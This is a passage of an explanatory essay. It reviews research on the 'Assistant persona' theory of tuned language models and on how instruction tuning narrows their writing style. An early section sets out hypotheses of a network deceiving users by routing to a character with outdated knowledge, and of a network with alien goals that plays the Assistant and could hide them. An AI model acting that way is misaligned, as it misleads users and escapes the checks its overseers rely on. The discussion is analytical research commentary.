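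The continuation closely resembles GPT-3's response to the request about the moon landing, even though the network that produced it had undergone years of further development. Post-training had not given this network a general tendency to carry out any request in its input. We would expect this if instruction following is a trait of the Assistant persona, because a notebook file has no Assistant in it.

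A simpler possibility is that training taught the model to answer after the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, with no character involved. The cat poem example can't rule this out, because removing the markers removes both the Assistant and the trigger for answering.

Another example in the same post is evidence against a fixed habit of answering as the Assistant whenever the chat markers appear. A user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder for text to be added later. Although the chat markers were present, the model replied with code for calling Anthropic's service. A program that calls this service might contain the same markers with the same placeholder between them, so the model seems to have continued such a program. The markers are strong evidence that the Assistant speaks next, but the rest of the text can outweigh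 them.

### A coin toss in the user's turn

If post-training affected only the Assistant's turns, the network should write the user's turns much as its base model does. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide its task. The task is calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or writing a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply if it lands tails. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice problem was among the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning among its least preferred. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice.

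Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. To check that it did not simply favour heads, the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and assigned heads and tails both ways, which gave 50 versions. The tuned model put much more probability on the side with the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

Probabilities of 88% and 1% predict a coin flip poorly. If coins in such messages land heads and tails equally often, these probabilities give an average loss of 3.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. So post-training made the network worse at predicting this part of the user's message, even though instruction tuning usually excludes the user's tokens from the loss.

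The coin toss shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own turns, because a tendency for events to turn out as the Assistant would like spread beyond them. It does not show that instruction following spreads in the same way, since nobody in the message asks for heads. The two cases are compatible. Carrying out requests seems to depend heavily on whether the Assistant is speaking, while some of the Assistant's preferences influence what other speakers write.

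It is less certain that the effect comes from preferences. The disliked task in the example is a mass poisoning, and safety training may have made any text that leads towards such a task less probable. Marks and colleagues report something similar outside a chat, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time they gave it the start of a list of instructions for producing anthrax. Repeating the coin toss with pairs of harmless tasks, one liked and one dull, would help to separate preference from the avoidance of harm.

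### What might stand behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues call their theory incomplete and describe several views of what else a tuned network might contain.

The *operating system* view extends the simulator account to tuned networks. In this view, post-training changes the characters, and perhaps adds something like a content filter, but the network still has no aims of its own. The coin toss is then explained as leakage, meaning that the Assistant's traits have become more probable in everything the network writes, including the user's lines.

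The *router* view adds a simple mechanism that selects characters. Suppose a network can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so the system deceives its users although neither character lies. A test for dishonesty in the character could miss this deception.

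The *shoggoth* view, named after a monster in horror fiction, holds that the network is itself an agent with alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves those goals. On this view, the network could in principle stop playing the Assistant, and the coin toss reveals preferences that the network has taken on as its own.

Marks and colleagues also consider that the network may simulate another character who is playing the Assistant, or a whole story in which the Assistant appears. Events in a story could turn out badly without the Assistant intending it. Simulating a story could also explain the coin toss, if the network had learned to write stories in which events favor the Assistant.

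Marks and colleagues count the notebook file as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because the network shows no sign of goals outside a chat. This evidence is reasonable but limited, since an agent that could hide its goals might also write ordinary base-model text. The coin toss is clearer evidence against the idea that a tuned network only predicts text, as are studies that found internal features specific to tuned models, although these were under 1% of the features in one study. Marks and colleagues think their observations do little to settle which view is right.

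Their main argument for the importance of characters is that they are easy to reuse. A pretrained network can already imitate people who pursue goals, so adapting one of these characters through training is simpler than building a new agent. However, reinforcement learning can also build agents from scratch. Networks that started with random weights have reached superhuman play in chess and Go without any human examples, so their skill can't come from imitating people.

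The theory is also hard to refute. It allows post-training to teach new abilities, and it allows the Assistant to be inconsistent, break character or be imitated badly. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 says that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then corrects itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying to combine conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. Behaviour that looks human counts in favour of the theory, but other behaviour may not count against it, because it can be explained as a failed attempt to imitate the Assistant. Marks and colleagues list as open questions what exactly a persona is and which kinds of learning the theory rules out.

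A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a character modelled on people. Another possible explanation is that the exchange closely resembled ordinary messages between a shop and its customers, so the model continued it as it had learned to continue such text in pretraining, without any stable belief that the Assistant has a body.

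The authors work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models in their examples. Anthropic has not released the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders can't repeat the coin-toss comparison. The company also shapes Claude partly through a written description of the character it wants, so it has an interest in the idea that character governs behaviour. The post does contain evidence that complicates the theory, including the coin toss.

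Marks and colleagues also doubt whether the theory will hold for future models, because heavier post-training may make them less like imitated people. Their impression is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. Another critic expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually, until it makes little sense to distinguish the character from the network. Researchers could look for this in Olmo 3, which is available as a base model and after each stage of post-training. Running the coin toss on every version would show at which stage, if any, the user's coin stops being fair.

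## How much stylistic range survives instruction tuning

A chat model writes as the Assistant by default, but people often want text in another voice. Suppose someone wants more messages like those of a tenant who texted "boiler's dead again lol". They could paste in twenty of her messages and have a model continue, or they could write an instruction such as "Write a text to a friend from a tenant whose boiler has broken." The model can pick up the lowercase and the "lol" from the pasted messages, but with only the instruction, it has to produce them without an example, right after reading a neatly punctuated sentence.

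A base model is suited only to continuing the messages, while a tuned model can also attempt to write from a description. Nieth and colleagues argue that continuation mainly tests what a model learned in pretraining, because the linguistic patterns are already in the prompt. Writing from a description tests whether the model can work out which patterns suit the situation. The two tasks produce different estimates of a model's stylistic range.

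### Continuing somebody else's text

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts of six kinds, including academic articles, fiction, blogs and film scripts. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the output with the human author's second passage. Four of the models were tuned (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the Instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters), and the other two were the base versions of the same Llama models. The researchers used a program to count 66 of Biber's features in every text.

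The tuned models wrote in a dense style with many nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors. One of its sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations, such as "development" from "develop", 2.1 times as often as people did, and passives that leave out the agent about half as often. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates. The 70-billion-parameter models mostly showed the same patterns as the smaller ones.

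Vocabulary shifted too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Both words would fit in a novel, but Reinhart and colleagues point out that people limit such words to certain genres, while the models use them in many.

A classifier that added up the evidence from each feature could tell the base models' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, compared with over 90% for the tuned models. A classifier that could also use combinations of features did better on the base models. So these models use each feature about as often as people do but combine the features differently. They also repeat themselves. Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as the human authors, largely because one document contains it 308 times. Such a loop ruins the document it appears in but barely changes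 an average over thousands of texts.

Models sometimes refused or gave short, unusable answers, so the researchers kept only the 8,290 texts that all six models had continued properly. This removed almost a third of the sample. If refusals were concentrated in violent or obscene passages, the comparison leaves out the texts on which a cautious model's writing would differ most from a human's.

#### How far a human text drifts

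People don't keep to exactly the same style for a whole text either. Milička and colleagues built this into their measure, using 500 English texts and Biber's six dimensions. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with the rest of the original. For each dimension d, the normalised shift is

b_d = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / SE of (human second part − human first part)

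where SE is the standard error, the expected sampling error of an average. The overall score is the length of the vector of shifts, B = √(b₁² + … + b₆²). Suppose that the differences between the two parts of a text have a standard deviation of 5 points on some dimension. Over 500 texts, the standard error of the average difference is 5/√500, or 0.22. A model whose continuations are 3 points too low on average then gets a shift of about 13.

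The best English result came from the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of a human text. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the third dimension, where most other models were far too explicit about what they were referring to. In one of the originals, a memoirist reflects on how casually she used to say "hope so". Llama continued in the same hesitant, conversational manner. GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and piled up adjectives such as "grounding" and "life-giving". (The researchers chose this example to illustrate the contrast.)

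The score can miss a loss of range because it averages positive and negative differences. If a model made fiction too formal and academic articles too casual by the same amount, the errors would cancel and the score would be zero, even though the model had pulled both genres towards the middle. Milička and colleagues' plots of individual texts make such a loss easier to see. The chat version of GPT-3.5 and a version that simply completes text differed mainly in fiction, and hardly at all in news and academic writing. The tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, which all had nearly the same score.

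Base and tuned models also received different prompts in this study. Both got the opening of a text, but only the tuned models, which tend to treat a passage as a problem to solve, also got an instruction, which asked for at least five thousand words in the same manner and style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* reports that the remainder of an English original was only about 1,500 words long. Asking for so much text might change how a model writes, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from the instruction.

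The text-completion version of GPT-3.5 had also gone through instruction tuning, yet at a temperature of 1 and without any instruction, it matched the English originals very well. Tuning had evidently not erased the other styles from this network. At a temperature of 0, it had the second-worst score of any English setting, although temperature made no systematic difference across the models.

#### Continuing texts in Czech

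In Czech, no model came close to Llama's English result. The best, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall score of nearly 40, a level that only the worst models exceeded in English, and then only barely. Part of the gap arises because the score grows with the number of texts and dimensions, and the Czech test used 676 texts and eight dimensions. A model that drifted equally far in both languages, relative to the ordinary variation in human texts, would score about a third higher in Czech. Even allowing for this, the best Czech result is still far from the original style.

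Base models had no advantage in Czech, because most of them could not write it. They repeated fragments or switched to English, and Milička and colleagues had to leave out Llama. GPT-3.5 in completion mode produced usable Czech, but it drifted about as far overall as the chat version. A base model's range depends on how much text in a language it was trained on, and Czech makes up a very small part of most training corpora.

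### Writing in a style on request

Nieth and colleagues tested seven tuned models on the harder task. Their prompts contained no part of the original text, only a description of the situation. For a conversation, it covered the people and the topics, and for the introduction to a research paper, it included the abstract. The five registers were conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, short stories and news. In each one the team compared 600 texts by each model with 600 by people, using a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

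MMD² = k̄(H, H) + k̄(M, M) − 2k̄(H, M)

Here k̄ is the average similarity between two texts, both taken from the human texts H, both from the model's texts M, or one from each. Two texts with identical feature counts have a similarity of 1, which falls towards 0 as their counts diverge. If the model's texts vary in the same way as the human texts, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. A model that wrote every text in one average style would do badly, because its texts would be much more similar to one another than human texts are.

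Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. All seven models' texts differed from human texts by more than this in all five registers. Conversation was especially hard for the models, and every model's dialogue was less involved, in Biber's sense, than real talk. The models overused participial clauses and nominalizations almost everywhere, as in the continuation tests. The models' ranking depended on the register. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, although they were smaller than several of the others, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles.

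Including one to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. It helped Llama 8B a great deal with stories and news, but the model did better on conversation with one example than with two or three. No model reached the human range in any setting.

These prompts may have made the task harder than necessary. In the story task, the researchers began each of the model's replies with "Certainly, here is my answer:" and put the same words before the human examples. The Assistant talks that way, but people on a creative writing forum don't usually begin their stories like that. The team did vary the order, tone and formality of its conversation prompts, which hardly changed the ranking of the models. The study included no base models, however, so it shows how far tuned models are from human writers but not how much of that distance comes from tuning.

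### Imitating one person

An individual's style is more specific than a register. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six commercial models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2. They gave each model three Amazon reviews by the same person, totaling about 2,100 words, and asked for a review of a different kind of product in that person's style. They chose 100 reviewers who wrote unusually consistently, which should have made imitation easier.

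The imitations were judged using a network trained to place texts by the same author close together. Two reviews were 0.20 apart on average when the same person wrote both, and 0.37 apart when different people did. A threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best, so an imitation counted as successful if it was closer than that to the person's own reviews.

| Model | Imitations that passed as the same author |
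|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Except for Gemini's, the imitations were on average no closer to the target's reviews than a stranger's would be. Gemini did better largely by copying. With the simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the sample reviews, compared with 58 matches between two sets of reviews by the same people. A longer prompt with an instruction not to copy reduced Gemini's matches only to 690. In one case, Gemini copied the sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" but replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

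People reuse their favourite phrases, so a good imitation of a person repeats some of them. Most of the models repeated fewer phrases from the samples than the reviewers did from one review to another, while Gemini repeated far more than the reviewers did.

The test had no human baseline, and a person who had to imitate a stranger after reading three reviews might fail just as often. It also included no base models, so these failures may have little to do with tuning. Some of the differences between the models may also be typographic rather than stylistic. A separate classifier sorted reviews by source with about 87% accuracy, but its list of the most useful words contains "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, probably because it treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters.

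### Variety between one text and the next

A writer with a wide range also produces different texts on different occasions. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) measured this variety in news writing by comparing lead paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and opening words. The older models, released before October 2023, were base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, and the newer ones were tuned models such as GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3.

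A detailed computer grammar of English analysed the sentences. The researchers counted grammatical constructions and "lexical types", which are classes of words that behave alike in a sentence, such as verbs that need two complements. They then computed the Shannon index:

H′ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of type i. This is the same entropy that appears in the training loss. Four constructions in equal use give an index of 1.39. If one of them accounts for 85% of all uses and the others for 5% each, the index falls to 0.59.

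The newspaper's own style hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Its writers used more varied constructions than any of the models, and the newer models used less varied constructions than the older ones. The older models used more varied lexical types than the journalists did, and the newer models again showed less variety than the older ones. So a decline in variety can sometimes bring a model closer to human writing.

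Gude and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning narrowed the output, but the newer models differ from the older ones in other ways too. Most are larger, and they were trained on different data. They were also told to act as a professional journalist and write a single paragraph, while the older models just continued the text. The newer models included fewer names, dates and measurements, perhaps because their training discouraged false statements. Leaving out such details would reduce grammatical variety even if the models had lost none of their ability to write in different styles.

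Comparing stages of training in the same model avoids most of these problems. Gude and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs significantly less diverse than instruction tuning alone, but helped models handle unfamiliar kinds of input. This suggests that the later stages of post-training account for much of the loss.

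Repetition also shows up in phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) found that in eight million tokens of text from various models, distinct four-word sequences made up 69% of the total, compared with 89% in the same amount of human text. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the human text. This study didn't compare the models with base models either.

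#### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix it

Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random, but raising it enough to recover lost variety can also make the text nonsensical. In the forum example from the account of the training loss, 70% of replies open politely and 30% rudely. Suppose that tuning changes these shares to 99.9% and 0.1%, a ratio of 999 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the ratio to its square root, about 32 to 1. Getting back to 70:30 would require a temperature of about 8. But the temperature applies to every token, so a sensible word that was a million times as probable as a nonsensical one would become only about five times as probable, and the vocabulary contains many thousands of nonsensical choices.

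The experiments fit this calculation. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues tested tuned models on story completion and free writing, and the outputs remained similar in meaning even at high temperatures. Milička and colleagues likewise found that changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on Biber's dimensions. Raising the temperature makes the choice of each token more varied, but a consistent change of register requires many choices that fit together.

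### Comparing a base model with its own tuned version

Reinhart and colleagues found in matched pairs of Llama models that tuning moved the models away from human writing. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reached the opposite conclusion from four matched pairs. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each one's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a large corpus of human text. The table gives the average of the 24 ratios, where 1 is the human rate.

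| Model | Base version | Tuned version | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes from the high p-values that alignment training does not make the distortion worse, but a high p-value means only that the test could not rule out chance. The average distortion more than doubled after tuning in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo it rose about thirteenfold. Since the test did not detect even that rise, it is too weak to show that two models write alike.

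The test is weak because a few extreme features dominate the averages. Tuned OLMo used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human corpus. Because the score averages 24 features, headings alone account for about 87 of the model's 104.6 points. The Llama-3.1-8B base model used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human corpus, which accounts for 7 of its 12.4 points. The phrase is rare in human text, so a few extra uses can change the result. A median, or an average of logarithms, would have been more reliable.

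The choice of comparison text also affects the ratios. People mostly ask language models for explanations, which contain more headings and lists than the average document in a mixed corpus. Mahapatra calls this *context shift* and rightly argues that it would raise the ratios even for a model that had learned every genre perfectly. The extra formatting should therefore not all be attributed to tuning. Reinhart and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each output with the next passage of the same human text, and the tuned models still differed from the human text more than the base models did. This is stronger evidence that tuning changes style, though it comes from one family of models released in 2024. OpenAI has not released the untuned versions of GPT-4o, and none of the studies of newer commercial models could include a base version.

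### Why tuning might narrow the range

Raters' preferences are one likely cause of the narrower stylistic range after tuning. Suppose that raters prefer bullet points to plain prose 60% of the time. Developers commonly turn such choices into a reward by taking the logarithm of the odds, so the reward for the bulleted answer is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. By Li and Liu's formula for reinforcement learning, training then multiplies the odds of bullet points by e^(0.405/β), where a small β lets the model move far from its starting point. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that used bullet points in 10% of its answers before training would then use them in 86%, even though raters preferred plain prose in 40% of their comparisons. If β is 1, the share would rise only to 14%.

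This is an idealised calculation, but it shows how a mild preference can become a near-universal habit. It also fits the finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces diversity more than instruction tuning does. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and Llama may have somewhat different habits because their raters had different preferences or because they were tuned on different tasks, but outsiders can't check this because the companies don't document their tuning publicly.

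Instruction tuning can narrow a model's style even when no raters are involved, because it trains the model to match the frequencies of a collection of text that is much narrower than the pretraining data and mostly written in one voice.

Some of the narrowing comes from the chat setting itself. Yun and colleagues found that the markers in a chat template significantly restrict what a model writes. Standing instructions have a similar effect. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long text that introduces ChatGPT to its role, its style shifted strongly in nearly every genre. It then resembled newer OpenAI models more than it resembled itself with a short instruction. The weights were the same in both cases, so the prompt must have caused the change. (The two set-ups also differed in the wording of the request to continue and where it stood, which may have contributed.)

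Two other explanations have less evidence behind them. Milička and colleagues suspect that davinci-002 did well partly because it was the last model in their sample trained without text from earlier language models. But Nieth and colleagues found that the Qwen models, which were trained on a lot of such text, were among the closest to human writers. They also note that Apertus, which was usually closer to people than Llama 3.3, had about 4 million tuning examples, while Llama had 10 million or more. The two models differ in almost every other way too, so comparing them can't establish that the number of examples was responsible. Apertus is fully open, so researchers could measure its style at each stage of training.

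### Getting the range back

For a long text in an established English style, the evidence favours giving a large base model the opening and letting it continue, though the model may occasionally get stuck in a loop or fail to end the text. The GPT-3.5 result suggests that a tuned model may do almost as well if it can complete text outside a chat, but many commercial services offer only chat.

Giving a chat model samples of the target style is worth trying, although Nieth and colleagues' results suggest only a small gain on average. More detailed instructions help even less. Gupta and Ishihara tried a longer prompt with explicit advice on imitating style, which barely changed most models' distance from the target author and made Grok's imitation considerably worse. They cite other work in which training a separate copy of a model on one author's texts was effective, but this takes more skill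 and computing than prompting because it changes the model's weights.

Developers could also change the training objective. Mahapatra tested *entropy regularisation*, which subtracts a reward for unpredictability from the ordinary loss:

total loss = next-token loss − λH

H is the entropy of the model's predictions, and λ sets how much it counts. With λ at zero, the best prediction for the forum replies is still 70% polite and 30% rude. With λ at 0.1 the split is about 68:32, and at 5 it is about 53:47. The extra term therefore makes the model's predictions more random than the replies it learned from.

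Mahapatra trained four small models from scratch with different values of λ. In the table, perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so lower is better.

| λ | Average feature ratio | Perplexity | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 80% |

Mahapatra recommends the strongest setting because it gives the most variety. But its loss is 9.6 bits per token instead of 5.6, and random words would also produce very few repeated sequences. A λ of 0.1 looks like a better compromise, since it brings the average ratio close to 1 and adds only 0.15 bits to the loss. Some features could still be overused and others underused, because the two would offset each other in the average. The experiment also changed only pretraining, in models with 410 million parameters, so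 it doesn't show that the method would restore stylistic range to an instruction-tuned model.

Nieth and colleagues propose using their measure during instruction tuning. Developers could check whether the tuning examples for each register vary as human texts do, track the model's distance from human writing during training, or train the model to reduce that distance. Unlike the average of single features, the measure would penalise a model for making all its texts alike. They have not tested the proposal. It would require a good sample of human writing for every register that matters, and matching the feature counts would not by itself make a story convincing or a news report true.

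Raters could also judge whether a text suits its situation instead of choosing which of two answers they like better. A model trained on those judgments might then write a text message about a boiler without a participial clause.
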